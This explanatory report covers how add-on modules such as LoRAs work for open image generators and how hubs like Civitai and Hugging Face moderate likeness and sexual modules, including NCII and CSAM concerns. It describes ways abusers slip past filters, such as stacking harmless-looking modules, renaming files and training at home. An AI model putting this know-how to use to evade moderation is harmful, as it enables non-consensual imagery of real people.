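# Governing the Hubs That Share LoRAs and Other Add-On Modules for Image Generators

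## How add-on modules and the hubs that share them work

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Anyone can download some of these generators, including Stable Diffusion and Flux. Since 2022, users have made and shared hundreds of thousands of add-on files, called modules, that change the pictures these generators produce. One module might add a watercolour style, and another the face of a living person. The full generator that a module modifies is called the base model. Websites called hubs store modules and base models, help people find them, and often run them.

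Two kinds of harmful image dominate the debate about these sites. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, whether photographic or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including synthetic ones where the law covers them. Consent is irrelevant to whether an image is CSAM, and some laws apply even if the child shown does not exist. A generated nude of an invented adult is neither NCII nor CSAM. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) likewise object to intimate images of real, identifiable people but take no position against erotic material as such.

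### From noise to a picture

The generators that people modify in this way are mostly diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes a large collection of captioned images, mixes random noise into them, and adjusts a neural network until it can predict the noise that was added. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and remove some of it. A second network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that guide each step toward an image that fits the prompt. To save computing, most of this happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

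Flux uses a close relative of this method. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked out its design from the public source code, because the developer, Black Forest Labs, had released no official technical documentation. During training, each mixture lies on a straight line between noise and image:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

Here x₀ is the noise, x₁ is the finished image, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image. Early Stable Diffusion versions used a network design called a U-Net, while *SHIFT* (2026) notes that newer systems increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models. A module file made for one design does not fit another.

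Everything a network retains from training is stored in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The larger versions of FLUX.2, the successor to Flux, have 32 billion weights, according to the latest revision of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At two bytes per weight, that makes a 64-gigabyte file.

Where that file is stored matters for governance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models, which users reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, from open ones, whose weights they can download. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, and the developer can refuse it. Users of an open model can run their copy of the weights offline, alter it and pass it on, and the developer doesn't see this and cannot recall the copy. Stable Diffusion's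 "safety checker", for instance, is separate software that checks each finished picture for explicit content, and someone running the model at home can leave it out. Developers can also build safeguards into the choice of training data or the weights themselves, but only experiments can show how well those survive the addition of a module.

### The LoRA formula

Changing a model's behaviour used to mean further training of all its weights and then storing a complete new copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. They were working on language models, and image-generator users took the method over later. Their hypothesis was that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a simple correction to its weights, even though the weights themselves are anything but simple. A network stores its weights in rectangular tables called matrices. For one such matrix,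 low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reads:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the base model's original matrix, with d rows and k columns, which training does not change. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA is the same size as W and can be added to it. The module's maker sets r, called the rank, far below d and k. Each row of BA is a weighted sum of the r rows of A, so a low rank limits how complicated the correction can be. The constant α sets the correction's strength, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly comparable when the maker picks a different rank. W′ is the matrix the generator then uses. B contains only zeros at the start of training, so the module changes nothing at first.

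According to Greenberg, Flux represents each small patch of an image and each fragment of the prompt as a list of 3,072 numbers. A square matrix that turns one such list into another has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 entries. At rank 16, A and B each have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 entries, so the module stores 98,304 numbers, about 1% as many as the full matrix.

The saving grows with the size of the model. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices. A hundred customised versions then took about 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Memory use during training also fell, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the computer no longer had to keep working data for the weights that stay fixed. Image generators are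 much smaller than GPT-3, so a home computer can train modules for them. Hawkins and colleagues say that a likeness module, which reproduces the appearance of a single identifiable person, takes about 15 minutes to train on consumer-grade hardware.

Because the correction is a plain addition, users can also stack modules:

W′ = W + (α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + (α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

Combining modules does not guarantee a good picture, and two from different makers may interfere with each other, but they often work together. This complicates moderation. A likeness module trained only on ordinary clothed portraits contains nothing sexual, and a module for a sexual act need not contain anyone identifiable. Loaded together, they can produce NCII, though an inspector who opened either file alone would find none. Sometimes the likeness module alone is enough, if the base model can already generate nudity.

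### Types of module, and where a likeness comes from

LoRAs are the most familiar modules, but hubs also carry several other kinds, and not every kind stores a person's appearance in the file.

| Type | What it contributes | Source of any real person's likeness |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | A subject, style or act | The file, if its maker trained it on that person |
| ControlNet | A fixed pose, outline or layout | Normally another module or the base model |
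| Image adapter | The ability to follow a reference picture | The picture the user supplies |
| Text embedding | A new "word" for a subject or style | The file, if its maker trained it on that person |
| Merged full model | The base model with corrections built in | The file, if a likeness module went into it |

Prompts are a poor way to describe exactly where a limb or a wall should go. ControlNet, introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023), lets the user also supply a guide image, such as a stick-figure skeleton, a tracing of edges or a map of distances from the camera. The method locks the base model, Stable Diffusion, and trains a copy of 13 of its 25 blocks. The copy receives the guide image and adds its output to that of the locked original. The connections between the two start at zero so that early training cannot damage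 the picture. The resulting file is far larger than a LoRA. Users can apply several guides at once, for example pose and depth. Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still includes ControlNet among the practical architectures for image and video.

A pose ControlNet works from a stick figure, which has no face, so it can only help with a likeness that comes from somewhere else. Edge tracings are less clear-cut because a tracing of a portrait keeps some of the sitter's outline, but that outline comes from the user's picture, and the downloaded file is the same for everybody.

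Image adapters let a generator take a reference picture as input alongside the text prompt. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the best known, IP-Adapter, at the Chinese company Tencent. An existing image-recognition network condenses the reference picture into a summary of its content and style, and the adapter converts that summary into four extra inputs of the kind the generator normally gets from text. In a standard generator, the prompt influences the picture through layers called cross-attention. The adapter adds a parallel set of these layers for the reference picture and sums the two results, leaving the base model unchanged. It has 22 million parameters and works alongside ControlNet and with customised models that descend from the same base. The file contains nobody's likeness, so a moderator who searched a hub for the names of real people could miss it, even though a user can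 pair it with a photograph of anyone.

Text embeddings are the smallest add-on files. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique called textual inversion, which uses three to five pictures of an object or style to find an embedding. This is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt and makes an unmodified generator reproduce the object or style. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) reports that the technique also works for people, and that an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is around 30 kilobytes, compared with more than 5 gigabytes for a fully retrained model. Unlike a LoRA, an embedding leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it can only steer the generator towards something it could already draw. Gal and colleagues caution that the resulting pictures are variations, which may differ from the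 original subject.

A merged full model is made by computing W′ for every matrix and saving the results. It runs without a separate module. Hu and colleagues point out that a merge can be reversed by subtracting BA to restore W, but this requires a copy of the module. Someone who downloads only the merged file gets W′, without W and BA as separate parts. Such files are common, but add-ons far outnumber them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used Civitai data up to the end of 2024 and counted 9,948 standalone models, which the site's users call checkpoints, and 221,304 add-ons that need a checkpoint to function.

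Image-editing models can alter a picture of a real person without a likeness module. They need only one photograph and a written instruction, and they return the photograph with the change made. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe free browser tools on Hugging Face that let anyone choose a photo of a person and receive an undressed version. People could still use such tools if a hub deleted every likeness module it held.

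### What a hub does, and where it can intervene

Civitai is the hub most closely associated with image modules. It opened in November 2022, a few months after Stable Diffusion's release, and Wagner and Cetinic call it the most active platform for sharing open text-to-image models. Hugging Face is far larger and more general. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, in July 2026 it hosted over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are demos that run a model in the browser. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, only about 50,000 of its 1.2 million models were text-to-image. Tensor.Art is a commercial hub that offers a library of modules and lets users spend credits to generate images in the browser.

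On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer. The US Justice Department has since been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The sale had not closed by 4 December, and the companies were still aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

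Much of what circulates on these sites is lawful and ordinary. About 30% of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's data carried the tag "anime", and the busiest cluster of tags concerned characters from franchises such as Dragon Ball, One Piece and Gundam. Illustrators use modules to keep a style consistent across a series of pictures, and sellers use them to place a product in different settings. Fictional characters and living artists' styles raise copyright questions, but those are separate from the problems of consent and abuse. A ban on all modules would affect all these users, so hubs have to distinguish between files, or between uses of the same file.

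They can do so at several points, because a hub performs several jobs that could be done separately. The most basic is storage. A hub can refuse an upload or delete a file later. Deletion stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have copies can keep using them to make images or upload them to another site. Wagner and Cetinic stress that this differs from ordinary content platforms, because an image on a social network is an end product, whereas a module is a tool for making any number of images.

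Hubs list files as well as store them, using search boxes, tags, download counts and rankings. Without these, most files would be very hard to find among millions. Civitai's "Celebrity" tag identified modules of real people so reliably that Hawkins and colleagues used it to assemble their data, and any other visitor could have used it the same way. A hub can remove a tag or keep a file out of search results while leaving the file available to people who have the link. User-written text also helps people find things. On Hugging Face, Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts comparing undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

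Hubs get their best view of actual use from hosted generation, where the prompt, any input photograph, the choice of modules and the finished image all pass through machines the hub runs or provides. The hub can refuse a prompt, decline to load a particular module, or check the output before the user receives it. It can do none of these things when someone runs a file at home. On Hugging Face, the author of a Space, who writes its code, shares this access and control with the company, which supplies the platform. Bouchaud and Semenzin showed how much an author can see when they put up their own editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. Either the author or the company could install a filter, so each can leave the job to the other.

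Some hubs also train modules for their users, a service Civitai has offered. The user must hand over the training pictures first, so the hub can act before a harmful module exists. A folder of photographs of one private individual is easier to recognise than the matrices that training produces. People with a suitable graphics card can train at home instead, so a check here mainly stops those who lack the equipment or the patience.

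Finally, Civitai has sold an in-house credit called Buzz, which users spend on generation and training. A hub can decide which activities its credits will buy, and it can stop creators from earning money from certain kinds of module while still hosting them. Taking payments also gives banks and card companies influence over the site. They can make their services conditional on Civitai deleting modules and filtering prompts, though they can't do either themselves.

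## What the hubs' rules say and how uploads are checked

Until the spring of 2025, Civitai's rules on real people covered the images on its site much more clearly than the modules that could make them. Users could not post images portraying a real person "in any mature or suggestive context", and Civitai gave examples of the clothing, poses and body parts it meant. But Hawkins and colleagues found no explicit ban in the policy on modules of identifiable people made without their consent. Someone could train a likeness module on an actress, advertise it with a few clothed portraits and stay within the rules, even though anyone who downloaded it could then generate nudes of her on their own computer.

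Some uploaders barely hid the purpose of their modules. One wrote in the description of a module depicting an adult-film performer that its explicit training pictures made nude results more likely. Other uploaders asked users not to make explicit images but did nothing to prevent it. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that such modules went against the intent of Civitai's terms but not their wording. The company wrote that it didn't "condone" depicting people in ways they had not agreed to, which is weaker than forbidding it.

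### The rules since 2025

Civitai closed this gap in two steps. It first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes. Then, in May 2025, Civitai announced that "real-person likeness content is no longer permitted". It gave a partly commercial reason, saying it had to comply to remain accessible to the general public and keep offering creators ways to earn. The new rule covers both clothed and nude likenesses, so moderators no longer have to guess what a module is for, but they still have to decide whether it depicts a real person, which can be hard.

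Civitai still allows adult content that involves no real person, but has moved it to a separate site. In late 2025 the company opened Civitai Green, a safe-for-work version that took ordinary card payments, and divided its Buzz credits by colour. Civitai told users that yellow Buzz worked only on the main site, green worked only on the new one, and blue worked on both but only for safe-for-work images. In April 2026 civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and mature material moved to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. A competitor's page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, describes civitai.red as having the full catalogue and accepting only cryptocurrency. Civitai's ban on real people, announced almost a year before this split, applied to the whole platform.

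Hugging Face's rules centre on consent. The policy that Hawkins and colleagues examined banned sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people represented, and a separate clause banned any content published without such consent. The broader clause matters more for modules, because a file trained on clothed portraits isn't obviously "sexual content". As written, the policy was stricter than Civitai's at the time. None of the description pages the researchers examined for models of identifiable people mentioned consent, and they judged that all of those models probably broke the rule. Almost 200 were nevertheless online in December 2024, so the researchers inferred that Hugging Face acted mostly after someone complained.

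Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the company emphasises consent because the law is still changing and because consent takes account of individual experience and cultural context. More recent terms, recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also require uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk before they publish anything that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can also restrict a model that breaks none of the listed rules if it sees an emerging machine-learning risk. The company therefore has ample authority to remove likeness modules. However, it would have to check for itself that uploaders have taken the required steps, since an uploader who intends the misuse is unlikely to try to prevent it.

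Tensor.Art restricted content because of payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site announced it was "temporarily" limiting models, tools and posts that involved pornography or real-world celebrities. Read literally, the celebrity rule does not protect private individuals such as a classmate or a former partner. Tensor.Art's main site has since become safe-for-work, and adult creators have a separate paid site, TensorHub.

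Hugging Face prohibits all sexual content involving minors. Civitai goes further and prohibits all photorealistic depictions of minors, so even an innocent-looking module of a real child breaks its rules. It has also banned any model or workflow designed to remove clothing from real or invented people. Its moderators have had more trouble with drawn and anime-style characters. They have struggled to write consistent guidelines for telling innocent pictures from exploitative ones, and they pass borderline cases to senior staff.

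### What a moderator can inspect

Civitai has described its checks in far more detail than the other two hubs have. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) published Civitai's answers to a survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. The answers cover the year to April 2025. Civitai later gave its own account in a blog post, *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). Thorn did not verify the answers, so both documents show only what the company says it does.

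A module's name, tags and description are the easiest things to check. Civitai told Thorn that it screens a model's filename, tags and other metadata for signs of minors. *From Regex to Real-Time* reports that Civitai's filters covered 18,000 concepts and their permutations at the start of 2025, but that Civitai had to wait days for a programmer to write a patch for each new evasion. Text filters catch a module with a film star's name in the title but can easily miss one titled "Walter White", which Hawkins and colleagues gave as an example of an actor, Bryan Cranston, appearing under his character's name. Filters also don't recognize the name of a private individual, and an uploader can always leave it out.

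Checking what surrounds a file can help moderators judge it. On Hugging Face, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found a video model of an actress whose description praised her "pink dress look", a reference to a film released when she was 15. A filter that read only the filename would have passed the model because nothing in the name marked it as pornographic, but it was in a directory with many others that clearly were. Under the rules in GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, moderators at the code-sharing site consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation tells users, where it links and what support its maintainers give.

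Preview images are the sample pictures that an uploader posts to show what a module can do. Civitai scans them for nudity and for people who appear to be under age, using its own classifiers and tools from Hive, a moderation company. It also compares uploaded images with a database of "known individuals", though it did not specify whose faces the database contains. This comparison can identify a celebrity module even when no name is attached, but it cannot be expected to recognise a private individual. Uploaders also choose their own previews, so they can pick images that reveal little about what the module can do.

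Civitai's users also check pictures, through a game called Knights of New Order in which they rate how explicit an image is. The company counts millions of ratings a month. By July 2026 it was paying 100 "gold" for each correct vote at the basic Knight rank, with 400 gold worth one Buzz, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*. At the price Hawkins and colleagues recorded, $5 for 5,000 Buzz, four correct votes would earn a tenth of a cent. Crowds can judge well enough whether a picture contains nudity, but they have no way to tell whether the person in it consented.

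Training images reveal much more, and Civitai reports that it reviews every set submitted to its own LoRA trainer, using metadata, Hive's tools and human moderators. If a set includes any minors, reviewers also look for adult sexual content in it, because a generator that has learned both can combine them. Portnoff and Simpson list 74 instances of CSAM found in these sets by April 2025, all of which Civitai reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. At that point Civitai had not yet begun matching material against outside organisations' lists of verified CSAM, a standard way to recognise known images. By November 2025 it listed Thorn as a partner in detecting CSAM. None of these checks covers a module that someone trained at home and uploaded as a finished file.

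Civitai can check an uploaded file's hash against a list of modules it has already removed. It blocks identical uploads and searches its collection every day for other copies. These checks only catch files that somebody has already identified as harmful. To learn what an unfamiliar module does, a moderator would have to load it into a generator and look at the results, and Civitai told Thorn that it did not do this before hosting. It had experimented with running models on a dedicated cluster, using preset prompts and automatic detectors, but lacked the hardware to do so for the whole site. It expected to launch a trial version later in 2025, but the list of working safeguards it published that November did not mention one.

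The law, as well as hardware, makes testing difficult. Meta, which also answered Thorn's survey, pointed out that US federal law makes it illegal to create CSAM even to test a safety system. A hub might therefore check separately whether a module produces nudity and whether it produces childlike faces, and infer from the results whether it could produce CSAM. That inference would be unreliable for a general-purpose model that can do both. Testing for an adult's likeness is legally simpler, because a clothed portrait is enough to show whose likeness the module produces, though the tester still has to recognise the face.

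### Checks on hosted generation

Civitai introduced early controls on hosted generation in December 2023, including a system that altered requests on mature themes to keep children out of the results. OctoML, which then ran Civitai's image generation, added its own filter for finished images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. A Civitai community manager warned users that this filter was very conservative and would probably block harmless images too.

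By 2025 Civitai was combining keyword filters with a classifier that also considered a user's earlier prompts, which helps detect an abusive request spread over several innocuous ones. Flagged prompts went to human reviewers. Civitai's hosted generators did not accept uploaded pictures, so users could not use them to undress someone in a photograph. Civitai also used small LoRA-like additions, which it calls semi-permeable membranes, to stop a model from generating certain combinations of content. It made some models available only for hosted generation, where these protections apply, which is a useful alternative to both deleting a model and letting everyone download it.

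Civitai also scans finished images for apparent minors and explicit content, and estimated that its in-house detectors were 75% to 80% accurate. At that accuracy, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when abusive images are rare. If 100 images in a million were abusive, and a detector correctly classified 80% of both abusive and harmless images, it would catch 80 abusive images, miss 20, and wrongly flag 199,980 harmless ones. Human reviewers would then have to find the 80 among about 200,000 flagged images. Civitai did not give separate rates for missed images and false alarms, so its actual miss rate and review workload could be quite different.

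In March 2025 it added a scanner based on a vision-language model, which can assess a picture against written instructions. Software from Moonbounce let its policy staff rewrite a rule and test it on hundreds of images before putting it into use. When payment processors required several new categories of restricted content that April, the change took hours, while *From Regex to Real-Time* estimates it would have taken weeks under the old system. Faster updates help when users keep finding new wordings, but the post gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many harmful images get through.

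On Hugging Face, Bouchaud and Semenzin found little evidence of moderation in the Spaces they audited.

Finally, a moderator can consider the uploader's history. Hawkins and colleagues recommended banning prolific uploaders after finding one Civitai account that had posted 975 celebrity models. But about half of the people who had uploaded such a model had uploaded only one, so a moderator could not have identified them from their record. Civitai told Thorn that it had banned 21,842 accounts for various violations by April 2025. Banned users can open new accounts. Invoke, a company that sells image-generation software, tries to prevent this by recognising the payment cards of people it has banned. If civitai.red does take only cryptocurrency, this method would not work there.

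### The commitments to Thorn

In April 2024, Civitai joined a child-safety programme run by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They ask companies that host other people's models to minimise hosting of models that generate CSAM and to have clear rules against them. Civitai promised an update every three months, but Thorn has since moved to annual reports. Thorn's 2025 list of participating companies includes Civitai, Stability AI, Google and OpenAI, but not Hugging Face or Tensor.Art.

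The best-known figures date from October 2024, when Thorn (2025) recorded that Civitai had blocked over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM and was removing about 5 to 10 such models a month. They did not reflect any new safeguards. Civitai had told Thorn that other work took priority, and Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024) updated only its numbers. Later reports gave these totals:

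| Civitai's report | Abusive prompts detected | Uploads blocked | Models removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over 120,000 | Over 400 | About 5–10 a month |
| January 2025 | Over 252,000 | – | 183 |
| Year to April 2025 | 338,292 | 380 | 258 |

Hawkins and colleagues took the October figures as a sign that takedowns can be effective if a hub pursues them proactively. The figures do show that Civitai was blocking and removing some content, but calculating a success rate would require the total number of abusive models uploaded, including those nobody noticed. Without that total, 400 blocked attempts could mean that a hub caught nearly everything or very little. Civitai couldn't have known the total either, because it wasn't testing new models before hosting them.

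The count of blocked uploads is hard to interpret because it counts attempts. Civitai automatically rejects copies of files it has already removed, so one person retrying the same file could account for several blocked uploads. The totals are also inconsistent. A running total cannot fall from over 400 to 380, so Civitai either changed how it counted or was counting something different in October. The removal figures are inconsistent too. At five to ten a month, removals from April to October 2024 would come to between 30 and 60, yet the total was 183 by January, and 258 over the year is more than 21 a month. Civitai may have got better at finding these models, people may have uploaded more of them, or the definition may have changed. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

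They also cover only models that someone had optimised for abuse, a much smaller group than the models capable of it. Portnoff and Simpson note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives can generate CSAM, and that Civitai had applied its semi-permeable membranes to only one series of downloadable models from that family. Civitai separately reported taking down 282 models after discovering that they could produce CSAM or other sexually exploitative images of children. It modified 15 of them and put them back.

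Civitai counted 191 confirmed CSAM images among its generators' outputs, compared with 338,292 abusive prompts. The prompt filters may have stopped almost everything. But Civitai introduced its output detectors only partway through the year, and given the accuracy it reported for them, they may also have missed many images.

Hawkins and colleagues found no Civitai model designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and concluded that the site seemed to enforce this rule well. Their finding is better evidence than the company's own totals because they had no stake in the result. But they worked from names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so they would also have missed a module with an innocuous label.

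### Proof of consent and requests for removal

A hub would need some evidence of consent to enforce a consent rule before publication. Hawkins and colleagues proposed requiring uploaders of a module depicting a person to state whether that person had agreed, and to supply proof before the hub hosted the file.

Another company in Thorn's programme already works in a similar way. Metaphysic, which makes AI video effects for films, gets its training data from the studios that hire it. Its contracts require the studios to obtain consent from the people shown, and its staff review every item. Metaphysic can do this because it has a few identifiable clients with something to lose. A hub deals with strangers, often under pseudonyms, and would have to establish whether a signature is genuine, whether it belongs to the person in the pictures, and what that person agreed to. Someone may be happy to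 appear in fantasy portraits but not in pornography, and the same module can produce both once a user has downloaded it.

Civitai's flat ban avoids most of these questions, but it also excludes people who did consent. It leaves open the question that matters most for private individuals, which is whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a living woman or is invented. Moderators have no simple way to tell, because invented faces can be equally realistic. In practice, protection for people who are not famous therefore depends heavily on somebody complaining.

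Civitai has invited people to request the removal of their likeness, and Hugging Face lets users report a model. But the person depicted first has to find out that the module exists, and may never do so if their name is not on it. Civitai's general form for reporting a model is also more demanding than its form for reporting an image, because it requires evidence that the offending picture came from that model. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself on social media will rarely know which model somebody used to make it.

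A complaint doesn't guarantee a response. When likeness modules deleted from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face, Hugging Face did not answer repeated questions about whether it planned to moderate them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer found dozens of models there whose filenames openly advertised pornographic images of female celebrities, which even a basic text filter should have caught. Hugging Face has acted inconsistently in other cases. It removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but left similar ones of Joe Biden online. Those were voice models, but a rule requiring the consent of the person represented gives no reason to treat the two men differently.

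## Counts of likeness and sexual modules on the hubs

Civitai could report how many modules it had removed but had no figure for those it had missed. Outside researchers have tried to measure the whole collection using each file's public metadata, which includes its name, tags, description, upload date and number of downloads. A script can gather this for hundreds of thousands of modules without anyone having to generate an abusive image. The three main counts predate Civitai's May 2025 ban on likenesses of real people, so they do not describe the site as it is now.

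### Likeness modules before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues started by collecting every Civitai model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439, of which 80% were LoRAs. Users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times, or about 433 times each. The 100 most popular averaged over 14,000 downloads but together accounted for less than a tenth of the total. The other 34,339 still averaged about 390, so demand went well beyond a few film stars.

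The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Uploads jumped in August 2024, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that this was because Flux came out that month. That is plausible, though the timing is the only evidence for it.

Of the top 100 models, 97 depicted individual women, one depicted a man, and two covered groups. Film and television performers accounted for 46, musicians for 25, adult performers for 14 and internet personalities for 13. Some models further down the list depicted people who could only loosely be called celebrities. Uploaders had also given 1,165 of the models an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

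Many uploaders hinted at a sexual purpose. They tagged 4,998 of the models "sexy" and 2,975 "pornstar", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave uploaders a good reason to avoid the more explicit words.

Tags can be wrong, so Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, then discarded little-used files and copies of the base models. On Civitai, they kept only LoRAs. This left 15,349 variants across the two sites. They read each model's name and description, and searched for the names online, to decide whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person. Such likeness models made up 35% of the Flux variants and 11% of the Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai, compared with 14% and 0.3% on Hugging Face. Judging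 by their names, about 96% of the people depicted were women.

The share of likeness modules among Civitai's Flux LoRAs rose through the autumn and reached 44.3% in December 2024. This figure covers only modules with "Flux" in the name and at least 250 downloads. Modules uploaded in December had little time to reach 250, so if likeness modules gained downloads faster than others, 44.3% overstates their share of everything people uploaded that month.

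One reason for the growth is that these modules take few pictures and little time to make. A guide on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 pictures for a Flux LoRA, and many makers reported using as few as 20, although some popular modules used around 200. Someone with a modest public Instagram account may well have posted 20 usable photographs. The 15-minute training time comes from a YouTube tutorial that required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which means a high-end home graphics card. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from makers and tutorials and did not train a module themselves.

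Wagner and Cetinic used a different marker, the "person of interest" flag that Civitai's records attached to models of real individuals. In their data, complete to 19 January 2025, 33,804 of 221,304 add-ons (15.27%) had this flag, a total within 2% of the "Celebrity" count. Both teams studied the same website at almost the same time, so the match is not evidence about other hubs, but it makes it less likely that either label was badly misleading.

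They also tried to identify these people by cleaning up the filenames, extracting personal names, and asking three language models for each person's full name, country, gender and profession. They kept an entry only if at least two of the models agreed on name and country and all three agreed on gender. After merging duplicates, they had 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were among the most common countries.

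A language model can recognise only people with a public record, so this procedure would tend to drop anyone who is not well known. The resulting counts cannot show how many private individuals had modules made of them. Wagner and Cetinic published the study in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, after 404 Media had used their data to trace deleted modules.

The earliest of the three counts gives the highest share. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected records of 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images posted up to 15 December 2023, and classified 23.54% of the models as "deepfakes". The later figure of 15% does not necessarily mean that the share fell over the following year, because Wei and colleagues used a broad deepfake category. They had ChatGPT sort the 500 most popular tags into themes, and two of them corrected the results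 by hand. The deepfake theme included "celebrity" and "real person", but also "model" and "realism", so a module that only made skin or lighting look more photographic could count as a deepfake.

| Count | Data up to | What counted as a likeness model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Any of 35 tags, including "realism" | 20,490 of 87,042 models (23.5%) |
| Hawkins and colleagues, by tag | December 2024 | The tag "Celebrity" | 34,439 models |
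| Hawkins and colleagues, by hand | December 2024 | A name or description pointing to a real person | 2,081 of 15,349 variants (13.6%) |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | A "person of interest" flag | 33,804 of 221,304 add-ons (15.3%) |

Civitai's whole collection grew from about 87,000 models to about 231,000 in 13 months. These totals are easier to compare than counts of likeness modules because they do not depend on what counts as a likeness. Unless the share of likeness modules fell sharply over that time, their number must have grown a great deal too.

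### Sexual content and how people train for it

Wagner and Cetinic examined the records of over 40 million images posted on Civitai and found that the share that was not safe for work (NSFW) rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They relied on Civitai's own ratings, which run from PG to XXX. When they compared pictures of women and men, they counted everything above PG as NSFW, which includes much material far milder than pornography.

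Civitai assigned the ratings using automatic classifiers and some human review. Wagner and Cetinic warn that such classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men. That could inflate the share in any given month, but a steady bias would not make it double. They also cite a rise from 56% to 73% between October 2023 and April 2024 in *Civiverse* (2024), an earlier dataset of 6.5 million images that they helped build.

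Wei and colleagues found NSFW tags on 16.97% of models but 72.05% of images. Part of this gap arises because a tag as mild as "sexy attire" could qualify an image as NSFW. Models without NSFW tags produced 37.05% of the NSFW images, so a hub that deleted every openly sexual module would still hold many files that people use to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues, who looked mainly for words such as "porn" and "hentai" in model names, classed only about 4% of their hand-labelled set as sexual.

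Wei and colleagues found that openly sexual models received 3.32 times as many downloads as the others. Wagner and Cetinic found several such models among the 30 most downloaded add-ons, including "Nudify XL: Better Bodies", with 363,060 downloads. However, the top add-on, with 594,253 downloads, was an embedding that people use to avoid common flaws in pictures.

Wagner and Cetinic also found the tag "sexy" on about 21% of models tagged "woman", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man". They then gave the ten most downloaded full models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". The generated women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Each model started from the same random noise, so these images illustrate the difference but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

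The way people caption their training pictures may be part of the explanation. A LoRA needs a caption for each picture, and writing captions by hand is slow, so many makers use software that tags pictures automatically. Several popular taggers get their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags and comparatively few for subjects such as nature or art history. Wagner and Cetinic checked for this influence in Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the tagging software for about 11,000. More than 70% of the add-ons matched Danbooru's vocabulary. Among models of real people, 42.6% contained Danbooru tags.

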